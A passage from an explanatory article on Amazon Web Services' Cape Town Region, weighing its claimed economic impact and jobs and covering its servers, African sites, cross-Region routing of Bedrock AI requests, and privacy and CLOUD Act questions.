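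AWS says all the jobs are at local businesses in the data centre supply chain, such as construction firms, power producers and maintenance companies, so the total excludes its own employees. The Israeli study describes its jobs in almost the same way, but AWS also breaks down that study's total of 7,700. About 2,600 of those jobs are at direct suppliers, 1,900 are further down the supply chain, and 3,200 are at businesses such as shops, supported by household spending. If the South African total has a similar make-up, about 1,900 of the 5,700 jobs are at firms that AWS pays, and about 2,400 are at businesses outside the data centre supply chain.

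People repeating the figure also changed "supported" to "created". Abdella told Business Day that "we've created about 5,700 jobs", and Hypertext wrote of 5,700 full-time jobs "being created". The model multiplies output by the usual number of workers per rand of output, rather than counting new posts. An electrician who spends half of one year on an AWS contract therefore adds half an FTE to that year, even if she would have had a job without it.

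### What the model cannot show

Input-output models produce gross figures, which count the activity connected with a project without subtracting what would have happened otherwise. A South African bank that rents servers from AWS might instead have rented them from Microsoft or kept its own server room. Some of the same spending on building work, electricity and technicians' wages would have happened in either case.

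How much of the economic activity is new to South Africa depends partly on where customers previously ran their systems. Before 2020, South African companies that used AWS paid for computing in Ireland and other countries. When such a company moves its systems to Cape Town, the electricity use, maintenance and technical work move to South Africa too, which is a gain for the country. When a company moves from its own server room to AWS in Cape Town, much of the activity only moves from one South African building to another.

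The model also assumes that suppliers can always find more workers, electricity and materials at the same price. South Africa has very high unemployment, so many of the guards, cleaners and labourers on an AWS site might otherwise have had no work. Experienced electricians and engineers are scarcer, and hiring them for a data centre may delay another project. During load shedding, power that one customer uses is unavailable to others, but the model counts AWS's electricity bill only as an addition to GDP.

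GDP also counts profit where a business operates, even if its owners live abroad, while gross national income subtracts profit that belongs to foreign owners. According to AWS, eligible South African accounts now contract with a local company, Amazon Web Services South Africa, instead of the American one. The sales therefore take place in South Africa, but the profit belongs to Amazon. The local company may also pay other parts of Amazon for software and other services. Those payments would be imports, which reduce the value added locally. AWS has not explained how its estimate treats them.

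In the Israeli study, AWS states that its method does not follow accounting standards, that no independent firm has audited it, and that the resulting figures differ from those in the company's official local accounts.

### The case that the estimate is too low

AWS argues that its studies leave out the most important benefit, the value customers get from the technology. In the Spanish study, AWS calls this its "key contribution" to the economy but adds that reliable estimates of it did not yet exist. A company that can rent a hundred servers for an afternoon may develop products it could not otherwise have afforded to, and a table of purchases between industries does not capture this. AWS also expects other technology companies to follow it to an area, and suppliers to learn skills they can sell abroad.

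For start-ups, AWS cites a 2018 paper by researchers from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that AWS services cut the cost of starting a business by 15% to 27%, as Business Day noted. This is good evidence for the value of cloud computing but weaker evidence for that of the Cape Town Region, because South African founders could already rent AWS servers in Ireland. The Region added only the benefits of proximity, such as shorter delays and the option of keeping data in the country.

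Keoikantse Marungwana, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also thought the figure of 5,700 jobs understated the benefits. He told Business Day that a job in South Africa typically supports a household of three to five people, which would mean roughly 17,000 to 28,000 people. He also expected companies to save money by moving to the cloud, and further investment by AWS, Huawei, Oracle and Microsoft to have a "positive domino effect". It is fair to count everyone a wage supports where many people have no wage of their own, but this does not make the estimate of jobs more certain. If only half of the jobs are additional, only half of those people gain.

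### What independent research has found about jobs

The most useful independent evidence compares places that received a data centre with similar places that did not. This helps show what would have happened without the data centre, which the model cannot estimate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and dates from 2026.

Dany Bahar and Greg Wright linked about 770 American data centres to employment and wage records for the surrounding counties, according to their article in Site Selection, a trade magazine. In counties that got their first large data centre, private employment rose by 4% to 5% over five to six years and wages by 3% to 4%, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. These results may still change, as the two researchers revised their earlier findings on jobs, wages and house prices after enlarging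 the sample, according to a note in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*.

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech found a slower effect of similar size. Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* reports that employment was 0.9% higher on average in the first three years after a county's first data centre opened and about 3.5% higher in the longer term, with richer places gaining more. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found lasting gains in jobs and in the number of businesses, but house prices rose too, and electricity prices rose later. An input-output model cannot show these price rises because it holds prices fixed.

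*Estudo observa pouco impacto dos data centers no mercado de trabalho americano* (Costa, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,500 American data centres that found little effect on local labour markets. The jobs it did find were mostly in transport and warehousing, security, technical services and property.

Together, the American studies suggest that a large data centre probably adds some jobs to the area around it. They are much weaker evidence of gains across a whole country, because a county can gain workers and businesses that its neighbours lose. The percentages also do not apply directly to South Africa. Cape Town has well over a million workers, so a 4% rise would mean more than 40,000 jobs, several times AWS's own estimate.

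Sources disagree much less about how many people work in a data centre once it is running. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that large ones need thousands of workers during construction but often employ only dozens to a few hundred afterwards. The mayor of De Soto, a town in Kansas, told Straight Arrow that he expected 150 to 200 jobs. Amazon (2026) says a typical AWS campus in Ireland supports just over 250 jobs a year. Few of these are programming jobs. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament, saw little sign that data centres would bring many jobs in programming or AI (Resvoll, 2026, *Teknologirådet*).

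Estimates that include suppliers are higher but show the same drop after construction. *Data Centers* (2026) cites a Brazilian input-output study of a 100-megawatt AI data centre. A data centre company helped to commission the study, which predicts about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and about 1,860 permanent ones. A twelve-year average, like AWS's 5,700, would not show any such drop. AWS could keep the average up by building continuously, but the jobs would then depend on its decision to keep expanding.

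### Studies of cloud adoption

AWS has also paid for studies with much larger figures, but these cover cloud computing from all providers. *Economic Impact Analysis Report* (Access Partnership, 2023) estimates that greater use of the cloud could be worth up to R185.9 billion to South Africa between 2023 and 2030 and support 142,300 jobs in 2030. A month earlier, TechCentral (2023) reported on a study by the consultancy Telecom Advisory Services that put the possible gain at R3.9 trillion over a decade, about 21 times as much for a slightly longer period. That study links each 1% increase in cloud use to 0.06% more GDP. Bizcommunity describes its method as econometric, meaning that it looks for statistical relationships in past data. Such a relationship can run both ways, since growing companies also have more money to spend on the cloud. The study values the cloud's contribution in 2021 at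 R14.3 billion, of which, according to Hypertext, 78% came from higher productivity across the economy and 22%, about R3.1 billion, from spending on cloud services. AWS's own estimate for Cape Town averages R9.7 billion of GDP a year from 2023 to 2029, about three times what all cloud spending in the country contributed in 2021. The methods differ, but the comparison suggests that AWS expected its sales to grow very fast. Adding either study's total to the R80 billion would count some activity twice, because AWS's sales are part of the country's cloud use.

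## What the money has built in Cape Town and elsewhere in Africa

AWS can reach its sales forecast for Cape Town only if it has enough machines there to rent out, and it does not publish how many it has. Its executives instead give the number of services it offers. In August 2025 Ball said AWS offered more than 140 services in Cape Town, up from 50 five years earlier, according to Tredger. A year later she put the number at 154, Malinga reported.

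### What a count of services measures

A service is a product that AWS offers under its own name, such as EC2 or the file storage product S3. Some services are huge businesses and others are minor tools, but each adds one to the total. Service Quotas, for example, counts the same as EC2, though it is a tool that shows customers the limits on their use of other services and lets them request higher ones.

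The total also depends on how products are grouped. AWS Fundamentals' *Africa (Cape Town)*, a list on a training site for engineers, contains 151 services. Eight of the entries are for the database product RDS and its versions, three are for another database, Aurora, and five each are for the file storage product FSx and the internet address service Route 53. Counting each of these four products once would cut the total to 134.

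According to Malinga, Erasmus said in August 2024 that the Region had over 160 services, which is more than Ball claimed in either of the next two years. Different ways of counting probably explain the discrepancy in AWS's figures, since the company is unlikely to have withdrawn 20 services from a Region it was expanding.

Even a consistent count of services would be a poor measure of capacity. Many services are software that runs on EC2 servers, so AWS can often add one without constructing a building or buying many machines. It could double the number of servers in Cape Town without adding any services. The rise from 50 to 154 does show that customers can do much more in the Region than in 2020, and that fewer of them have to send part of their work abroad.

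Cape Town still has the three Availability Zones it opened with, which is typical for an AWS Region. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* lists 124 zones in 39 Regions worldwide, an average of just over three. Northern Virginia, the oldest Region, has six. The number of zones is a poor guide to a Region's size, because AWS can add buildings to a zone without changing the count.

Cape Town comes closer to the largest AWS Regions in the number of services it offers than in the number of server types. AWS offered more than 200 services worldwide in January 2023, according to its press release, which TechCabal published as *AWS Launches New AWS Local Zones location in Lagos, Nigeria*. Cape Town's 154 services would be about three quarters of 200, but the true share is probably lower because AWS has launched more products since. Cape Town has about a third of the server types AWS sells.

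### Newer servers

AWS names its servers by purpose, generation and processor. M servers balance processing power and memory, C servers have more processing power relative to memory, and R servers have more memory. A higher number means a newer generation. An "i" after the number means an Intel processor, and a "g" means Graviton, a processor that AWS designs itself.

On 22 August 2025, AWS made R7g servers available in its Cape Town Region. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 R7g instances now available in Africa (Cape Town)* (2025), the servers' Graviton3 processors are up to 25% faster than Graviton2 processors. AWS also says that Graviton3 servers use up to 60% less energy than comparable EC2 servers for the same performance.

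A larger batch of server types arrived in February 2026. AWS's *Relevant News for Cape Town* lists M7i on 19 February, C7i and the storage server I7ie on 24 February, and M8i on 25 February. The table compares four of these arrival dates with the month AWS first released each type anywhere.

| Server | First release | Arrival in Cape Town | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R7g | February 2023 | August 2025 | 30 months |
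| M7i | August 2023 | February 2026 | 30 months |
| C7i | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
| M8i | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |

For most of this period, South African customers who wanted a current server had to rent one in another Region. M7i reached Cape Town only six days before its successor, M8i. The six-month delay for M8i is a clear improvement, but it is a single case, and in November 2026 the Region still lacked several other eighth-generation families, including X8i, C8ib and C8id.

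An older server can do the same work as a newer one, but usually at a higher cost. AWS says its newer M7i servers do up to 15% more work per dollar than the M6i. Websites and office systems that are idle for much of the day gain little from this, while companies that process video or large amounts of data around the clock gain more.

These announcements show that AWS was still buying equipment for Cape Town in 2025 and 2026, the years for which it has published no spending figures. How much it bought is unclear, because AWS can announce a server type whether it has installed a few racks or several hundred.

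### Choice and price

Cape Town offered 491 of AWS's 1,424 instance types, or 34%, in November 2026, according to *Africa (Cape Town)*, a page on the price comparison site CloudPrice. An instance type is one size of one kind of server, and one kind, M8i, comes in 13 sizes, so the selection is less limited than it sounds. Most customers can find something suitable among the 491, and the gaps mainly affect those who need unusual amounts of memory, very fast disks or particular AI chips.

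Cape Town is one of AWS's more expensive Regions. CloudPrice compares prices for the same set of common servers across 36 Regions and ranks Cape Town 32nd, counting from the cheapest, with an average of $0.2892 an hour. That is 19.9% more than the average in the cheapest Region, about $0.2412.

At the average price, a server that runs continuously, or about 730 hours a month, costs about $211 a month in Cape Town and $176 in the cheapest Region. A South African company that moved such a server to Ireland or northern Virginia would therefore save at most $35 a month. At the spring 2026 exchange rate of 17.1 rand to the dollar, that is about R600 on a bill of R3,610. With 100 servers, the company would save up to $42,000 a year.

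The exchange rate also affects the bill because AWS sets its prices in dollars. If the rand fell to 20.3 to the dollar, the rate behind AWS's $1.5 billion figure, the monthly bill would rise by about R680, slightly more than the extra cost of using Cape Town.

Before February 2026, customers in Cape Town could pay extra for both the location and the older servers. If a job gained the full 15% from moving from M6i to M7i, and Cape Town was 19.9% more expensive than the cheapest Region, running that job on M6i in Cape Town would have cost about 38% more than running it on M7i in the cheapest Region. Most jobs would have gained less than 15%, so 38% is close to the upper limit.

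CloudPrice's figures are probably good enough for rough comparisons, but the page has at least one clear error. It puts AWS's Spanish Region 3,937 km from Cape Town, less than half the real distance.

For some customers, shorter delays or keeping data in South Africa easily justify the extra cost of hosting in Cape Town. A company that runs a large calculation overnight may not need a nearby server. Many customers can run their live systems in Cape Town and less urgent work elsewhere.

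### Sites in the rest of Africa

Cape Town is AWS's only Region in Africa. AWS has smaller sites in several other countries, but some of the sites it has announced do not exist yet.

| Place | Site | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lagos | Local Zone | Operating since January 2023 |
| Nigeria | Edge locations and Outposts | In place by January 2023 |
| Nairobi | Edge location | In place by April 2020 |
| Kenya | Development centre | An office for software developers |
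| Johannesburg | Local Zone | Announced in 2022, not on AWS's June 2026 list of open zones |
| Nairobi | Local Zone | Announced in 2022, not on AWS's June 2026 list of open zones |
| Rwanda | Outposts | Available to order since January 2026 |
| Konza, Kenya | Outpost | Part of an agreement signed in August 2026, with no opening date |

Customers cannot rent servers at AWS's development centre in Kenya or at its Nairobi edge location, which AWS mentioned in its launch post for the Cape Town Region.

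#### Lagos

The Lagos Local Zone opened on 25 January 2023, alongside zones in Lima and Querétaro, according to AWS (2023). Its first customers and partners included the bank Stanbic IBTC and the marketing technology company Terragon. Its main advantage is speed. Lagos is about 4,800 km from Cape Town in a straight line, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip between the two cities takes at least 48 milliseconds, and longer in practice because undersea cables follow the coast. AWS promises users near a Local Zone a delay of less than 10 milliseconds.

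The difference matters for online games, live video and financial trading. It matters less for an ordinary web page, although a page that sends many requests one after another will load noticeably faster.

Customers in Lagos can rent T3, M5, C5 and R5 servers, as well as G4dn servers, which have a graphics chip. They can attach one type of disk, use AWS's tools for running software in containers, and connect their offices through a private line. AWS's table of Local Zone features does not list S3 file storage or the RDS database service for Lagos. A Nigerian company can install its own database on a rented server in Lagos, but it has to use a Region if it wants AWS to run the database.

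Newer Local Zones offer more than the one in Lagos. Hanoi opened in June 2026 with C7i, M7i and R7i servers, two generations ahead of most of those in Lagos. It also has S3 storage and can keep snapshots (backup copies of disks) inside the zone (AWS, 2026). Athens, which opened the same year, has both features too, and AWS promotes them as a way to keep data in Greece. In 2023, AWS told banks and government agencies that the Lagos zone could similarly help them keep data in Nigeria. But it does not list local snapshots there, so customers who want their backups to stay in the country have to arrange them another way.

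#### What a Local Zone needs from its Region

Every Local Zone has a parent Region whose control plane manages it, as AWS explained when it opened three American zones in 2021. The control plane is the software that starts, stops and configures servers, so when a developer in Lagos starts a server in the Local Zone there, the instruction goes through Cape Town.

If the connection to Cape Town failed, servers already running in Lagos could probably keep serving local users through the zone's own internet link. Customers would have trouble starting new servers or changing existing ones, and any application that relied on a database in Cape Town would stop working properly. Lagos has only one zone, so a company that wants a second copy of its system has to keep it in Cape Town or with another provider.

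AWS has not said how large the Lagos site is. DCD repeatedly asked the company which buildings its Local Zones use and what equipment they contain, but AWS did not provide details.

#### Johannesburg and Nairobi

In February 2022, AWS listed 32 cities outside the United States where it planned to open Local Zones within two years, according to ITPro's *AWS brings Local Zones data centres to 32 new cities*. The list included Johannesburg and Nairobi but not Lagos.

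AWS gave an earlier date for Johannesburg. In May, Moyo (2022) reported in *AWS to strengthen cloud presence in Joburg* that the zone would open later that year. AWS had first told ITWeb that the zone had launched in February, and ITWeb published a correction. The announcement was in February, so someone at AWS may have confused it with the launch.

Neither zone had opened by June 2026, when AWS listed Lagos as its only African Local Zone. A year earlier, *The Lay of the Land (of Local Zones)*, by the communications network research firm TeleGeography, had described Nairobi as announced but not launched. In her 2026 summit speech, Ball said AWS intended to keep expanding its infrastructure across Africa, but Malinga's report of the speech mentions no new sites.

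AWS has fallen behind schedule on other continents too. Of the 32 cities on the 2022 list, 15 had a Local Zone in 2026. Amsterdam, Berlin, Toronto and Rio de Janeiro were among the 17 without one. AWS may have decided that some of these cities had too little demand, or that a nearby Region served them well enough. But it opened Local Zones in Hanoi and Athens more than two years after its own deadline, so it could still open them in Johannesburg and Nairobi.

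The delay in reaching Cape Town probably matters more in Nairobi than in Johannesburg. A round trip takes at least 13 milliseconds from Johannesburg and about 41 from Nairobi. Data sent from Johannesburg also stays in South Africa. Kenya has no Local Zone for AWS customers who want to keep their data in the country, which helps explain the interest in an Outpost.

#### Outposts in Rwanda and Kenya

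AWS began offering Outposts racks, cabinets full of its own servers, in Rwanda on 22 January 2026. AWS (2026) said it could now ship the racks to customers' buildings there and install them, but it did not name a Rwandan customer, so the announcement did not add a site.

Kenya's Technopolis Development Authority signed a collaboration agreement with AWS in August. *Konza, Amazon Partner to drive Kenya's digital transformation* (Omelo, 2026) reports that the agreement covers training, support for start-ups, help for public bodies that want to use the cloud, and "technical leadership and oversight" in establishing an Outpost at Konza. ITWeb Africa's *AWS, Konza team up on hybrid cloud infrastructure* describes the Outpost similarly.

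*Konza, AWS Explore Local Cloud Outpost, Startup Center in Kenya* (Musoba, 2026) is more cautious. It reports that the partnership "could include" an Outpost, one of several ideas the two organisations were exploring. The accounts are compatible if the two sides have agreed to work towards an Outpost but have not yet ordered one. None of the three reports gives a price, size or opening date.

An Outpost would let a Kenyan ministry process records in its own country using the same tools as any other AWS customer. But the ministry would have to provide the building, the electricity and a reliable connection to the Region that manages the equipment, probably Cape Town. Its capacity would also be limited to the racks on site, without the spare machines in a Region that let the video company Animoto expand so quickly in 2008.

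### Whether the R30.4 billion pays for any of this

AWS states in its fact sheet that the R30.4 billion is for the Cape Town Region. The new servers of 2025 and 2026 are part of that Region, so AWS almost certainly counts them toward that amount, although it has not published their cost.

It is less clear whether the R30.4 billion includes the Lagos zone. The zone's technical name, af-south-1-los-1a, begins with Cape Town's code, and AWS could reasonably count it among the Region's costs. But the R30.4 billion covers spending from January 2023, the month the zone opened, and AWS had probably paid for most of the building work and equipment by then. Any Lagos spending in the total would therefore be mostly running costs and later upgrades.

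AWS came closest to linking the money with other sites at its 2024 summit. Gibson reported the R30.4 billion and then quoted Erasmus on accelerating investment across the continent, with new offices and Local Zones among his examples. He did not attribute any of them to that sum. The plan is for cloud infrastructure in South Africa, so it could cover a Johannesburg Local Zone if AWS ever built one.

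The Konza Outpost may not be an AWS investment. Customers normally rent an Outpost from AWS for a fixed term. Unless AWS has agreed to donate the hardware, the Kenyan authority or the organisations that use it would be paying AWS.

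## Where AI requests from Africa are processed, and under which law

A company in Cape Town can use some of the world's most capable AI models through AWS's local Region, but almost certainly none of them runs there. Amazon Bedrock opened in Cape Town on 19 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025). Bedrock forwards each request to a Region elsewhere in the world and returns the answer to Cape Town. The R30.4 billion therefore probably pays for the servers that send AI requests and store the results, while AWS's spending in other countries pays for the chips that process the requests.

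### Why large models need special chips

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters, which its developer sets during training. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the computer multiplies and adds using the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB of memory. If the model uses every parameter for every token, the computer has to read 2.8 TB from memory every second to write 20 tokens a second.

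Ordinary processors do relatively few calculations at a time, and their memory is usually too slow for processing AI requests. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images, does thousands of simple calculations at once and has much faster memory. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* says the company rents out servers with GPUs because they do this kind of arithmetic efficiently.

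Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in fewer bytes. Many recent models also save calculation by using only some of their parameters for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, so AI servers combine several chips. AWS's G7e server has up to eight GPUs with 96 GB of memory each (*Announcing region expansion of G7e instances on SageMaker AI inference*, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would fit on two of them. The P6-B300, with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, has 2.1 TB. AWS (2026) recommends it for models with a trillion parameters, which take up 2 TB at the same two bytes each.

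### The AI chips in Cape Town

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Types* (December 2025) lists 28 current families of servers with specialized chips, a few of which are for work other than AI, such as processing video. Only two of the 28 appear under Cape Town in *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, a list on cloudonaut, a site for AWS engineers. They are G4dn, whose G stands for graphics, and Inf1, named after Inferentia, an AI chip that AWS designs itself.

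AWS (2020) announced G4 servers for Cape Town on 12 August 2020, less than four months after the Region opened. The servers contain Nvidia's T4 GPU, and AWS suggested them for jobs such as classifying images, recognising speech and translating text. The software company RunsOn still lists the smallest G4dn server in Cape Town, at $0.698 an hour, 33% more than in northern Virginia. Inf1 servers use the first Inferentia chip. AWS (2021) claimed that they cut the cost of each AI answer by up to 45% compared with G4dn. However, it recommended them for tasks such as image recognition and spotting anomalies, which usually need much smaller models than a modern chatbot.

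Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026) contradicts this, stating that AWS, Google and Microsoft list no GPU servers of any kind for their South African regions. This is wrong for AWS. Spheron seems to have relied on AWS's promotional page for the Cape Town Region, which names no GPU servers. Spheron also rents out GPUs in other countries, so it has a commercial interest in a shortage in Africa. Its narrower claim, that customers cannot rent Nvidia's much more powerful H100, H200 or B200 there on demand, is consistent with the cloudonaut list.

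That list leaves out the servers that AWS added in Cape Town in February 2026, so it must be older. AWS could have installed newer AI chips there since the list was made, but its announcements suggest that it has put them in other Regions. The February servers all had ordinary processors, according to AWS's news feed for Cape Town. In July, AWS made G7e available for one of its AI services in Seoul, London and Tokyo. On 28 August, nine days after the first report of Ball's speech about the $1.5 billion, AWS extended the P6-B300 to Hyderabad and São Paulo. Seoul and three American Regions already had it.

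A T4 has 16 GB of memory, and the biggest G4dn server AWS sells has eight of them, or 128 GB in total. That is too little for the 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. One P6-B300 has about 16 times as much memory as that G4dn server.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurer in Cape Town uses AWS servers there to run its own program for summarising claims. AWS's *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference* (2026) explains what happens when such a program calls one of the Claude models from the American company Anthropic.

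1. The program sends the claim to Bedrock in Cape Town, the source Region. The model's name in the request starts with "global", which allows Bedrock to use Regions around the world.
2. AWS checks that the insurer has three permissions: one for global routing, one for the model as listed in Cape Town and one for the model in other Regions.
3. Bedrock chooses a destination Region with free capacity.
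4. The claim travels there in encrypted form over AWS's own network.
5. The model reads the claim and writes a summary.
6. The summary returns to Cape Town, also encrypted, and AWS records the request in its monitoring logs there.

AWS calls this global cross-Region inference. Its *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) presents it as extra capacity for sudden peaks in demand, and customers in large Regions can use it that way. Customers in Cape Town, however, cannot use Bedrock's models there without it.

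Encryption protects the claim in transit, but the destination machine must decrypt it before the model can process it. AWS says stored data, such as logs and document collections, is "designed to remain" in Cape Town. The insurer's records can therefore be complete and local even though every claim was processed in another country.

In its April 2020 launch release on Business Wire, AWS told customers that they could store content in South Africa and that it would "not move unless they choose to move it". Global routing is compatible with that promise because the insurer chooses it when setting up the program. However, a developer who sees "Cape Town" in the settings could easily choose global routing without realising it.

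### Which models customers can reach

AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists three ways to process requests. In-Region processing keeps a request in one Region, geographic routing keeps it within an area such as the European Union, and global routing can send it to any Region that supports the model. Customers can reach 23 models from Cape Town, but only by global routing.

| Developer | Models available from Cape Town | Examples |
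|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 4 | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| TwelveLabs | 2 | Pegasus 1.5, for analysing video |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | Kimi K3 |
| Z.AI | 1 | GLM 5.3 |

The list includes none of Amazon's own Nova models, although customers in Tel Aviv and the United Arab Emirates can reach one of them through global routing.

The chips in Cape Town are better evidence that no model runs there than the lack of an In-Region option, since they have far too little memory for models the size of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The lack of an In-Region option does not prove it by itself, because AWS also offers none for that model in northern Virginia, its oldest Region. A Region outside the richest countries can still host many models. AWS lists over 30 that run entirely within its São Paulo Region, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

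The insurer can turn off global routing by removing one of the three permissions or adding a rule that blocks it. That would leave it with no Bedrock models in Cape Town. It could instead call Bedrock in London, where AWS offers In-Region processing for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The claims would still leave South Africa, but the insurer would know which country they went to.

Large organisations often block every Region they have not approved. AWS marks the destination of a global request as "unspecified", so these organisations have to allow that value for the requests to work, and they can then no longer approve countries one at a time. *Implementing Cross-Region Inference with Amazon Bedrock while Maintaining Your Landing Zone Structure*, by AWS employees Nocaj and Rollwagen, describes reconciling these blocks with cross-Region inference as a particular challenge for companies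 that must keep data in certain places.

### How much delay the distance adds

The West Africa Cable System, one of several undersea cables between the Cape Town area and Europe, runs for about 14,500 km to Britain. Light travels through optical fibre at 200 km per millisecond, so a request would take about 73 milliseconds to reach London, and the round trip would take about 145.

Spheron reports measured round trips of about 166 milliseconds between Johannesburg and London and 235 between Johannesburg and New York. The stretch between Johannesburg and Cape Town takes at least 13 milliseconds, so the estimate for London looks about right. Round trips could take longer than that, because Bedrock could route requests to a Region much further away. Tokyo is about 14,700 km from Cape Town in a straight line, and cables take a longer route.

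For most uses, the model's speed matters more than the distance to London. Writing a 200-token summary at 50 tokens a second takes four seconds, and the trip to London adds 145 milliseconds, or less than 4%. If a program shows the words as they arrive, the user waits the extra time only once. The delay is easier to notice in a spoken conversation. It also adds up when an AI agent makes many calls that each depend on the last. Forty such calls would add about six seconds.

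Customers elsewhere in Africa may get faster responses if their requests bypass Cape Town. Spheron lists latencies of 114 milliseconds from Lagos to London and 73 from Lagos to Johannesburg. If Johannesburg's figures approximate Cape Town's, a request from Lagos that goes through Cape Town to London takes about 239 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the direct route. From Nairobi, the figures are 130 milliseconds directly and 221 through South Africa. The Cape Town Region therefore makes most sense for AI requests from customers whose programs and data are already there.

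### The comparison with Auckland

New Zealand also has a single AWS Region, in Auckland, and relies on other Regions for Bedrock. But according to *Run Generative AI inference with Amazon Bedrock in Asia Pacific (New Zealand)*, AWS offers customers there geographic as well as global routing, and the geographic option keeps requests within Australia and New Zealand. A hospital in Auckland that uses it still sends patient data abroad, but knows that the data goes only to Australia.

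This advantage covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. AWS plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 8 April 2027. For newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Auckland, like Cape Town, has only global routing. Customers in Auckland have to choose between the newest models and control over where AWS processes their data.

Auckland has this choice because Australia has two AWS Regions, in Sydney and Melbourne, with newer AI chips. AWS's only Region in Africa is in Cape Town. To offer an African equivalent, AWS would have to install enough modern chips there to run at least one model, or build another Region on the continent.

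### Running a model wholly in Africa

Customers can avoid sending data abroad by running a model themselves. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can install these open-weight models on a rented server. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 8 GB, so it fits on a single T4 GPU in Cape Town with room for the text it is processing. The smallest G4dn server costs about $510 for a month of continuous use.

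AWS also rents G4dn servers in its Lagos Local Zone, so a Nigerian company could run a small model inside Nigeria. Customers can do light AI work without AI chips, since AWS promotes its ordinary M7i servers in Cape Town for some machine learning.

A small model can sort emails or pull names and dates out of documents. It is much less capable than the models in the table, and the customer has to install it, secure it and keep it running. The customer also pays for the server at night, when nobody is using it.

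Running a larger model requires another provider. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, had 3,000 Nvidia GPUs operating in South Africa by mid-2026 but reserved them for large customers under contract, according to Spheron.

### What African privacy laws require

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) covers information about identifiable people and, where applicable, companies. It does not generally require anyone to process that information inside South Africa. Section 72 forbids an organisation to send personal information to a third party abroad unless it can rely on at least one of several conditions:

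- A law, binding company rules or a binding agreement requires the recipient to protect the information adequately, by standards similar to POPIA's.
- The person concerned consents.
- The transfer is necessary for a contract with that person, or for one made in their interest.
- The transfer benefits the person, who would probably agree, but it is not reasonably practicable to ask.

The insurer would most likely rely on a binding agreement. That condition concerns the recipient's obligations, so one contract with AWS could in principle cover processing in many countries. That makes global routing easier to justify under POPIA, though the insurer remains responsible for its customers' information.

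Insurance claims often contain medical details, and section 57 requires an organisation to get prior authorisation from South Africa's Information Regulator before sending health data, or information about children, to a third party in a country without adequate data protection. With global routing, the insurer cannot tell in advance which country will receive a claim. Sending claims directly to London would make the legal assessment much simpler, because the insurer would have to consider only one foreign country.

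AWS leaves this assessment to its customers and advises them to consult their lawyers about POPIA and any rules for their industry. It recommends geographic routing for customers who must keep data in a particular area and global routing for others, but customers in Cape Town can use only global routing.

| Country | Main rule for sending personal data abroad | When the data must stay in the country |
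|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The sender needs adequate protection, consent or another listed reason | No general requirement |
| Nigeria | The destination needs official approval, or the sender needs safeguards or a listed exception | No general requirement |
| Kenya | The sender must show safeguards or have consent or another listed reason | When the data is strategic to the state |

The Nigerian law and section 72 of POPIA both prohibit transfers abroad, with exceptions. This makes them more alike than Spheron suggests when it calls the Nigerian law stricter because it starts with a prohibition. In practice, they differ in the paperwork they require. Nigeria's data protection authority has not recognised the United States as having adequate protection, so a Nigerian company that sends data there needs contractual clauses, consent or another accepted basis. Organisations that handle data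 about more than 200 people in six months may also have to register with the authority.

Of the three countries, only Kenya has a general privacy law that can restrict where data is processed. Organisations must process personal data that is strategic to the state's interests through a server and data centre in Kenya, and keep at least one working copy there. Bedrock's table lists no Kenyan site, so a Kenyan ministry probably could not use Bedrock for such data, even if AWS installed the planned Outpost at Konza and the ministry stored its records on it.

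Spheron concludes that most AI work can legally run abroad. The company would profit if readers accepted this, but the wording of POPIA supports it. Banks, hospitals and public bodies may face stricter rules under industry regulations or contracts. South Africa's regulator can fine organisations up to R10 million for breaking POPIA, and it fined the country's justice department R5 million for ignoring an enforcement notice.

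### What American authorities can demand

American law can apply to data stored in Cape Town if the provider is American. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, whether the data is in the United States or abroad. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland.

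Even under the Act, American investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to read the content of emails or files in AWS's data centres. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime. For some other records, such as account details, a court order or subpoena can be enough.

South African customers generally contract with Amazon's local company, but this is unlikely to protect their data from American courts. Amazon owns the local company, and a court would probably consider whether Amazon controls the data, not which subsidiary signed the contract.

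AWS can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand. The Act has a special procedure for when the customer is not American and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The United States made its first such agreements with Britain and Australia. If a country has no agreement, the provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh a conflict with foreign law, which gives customers less certainty.

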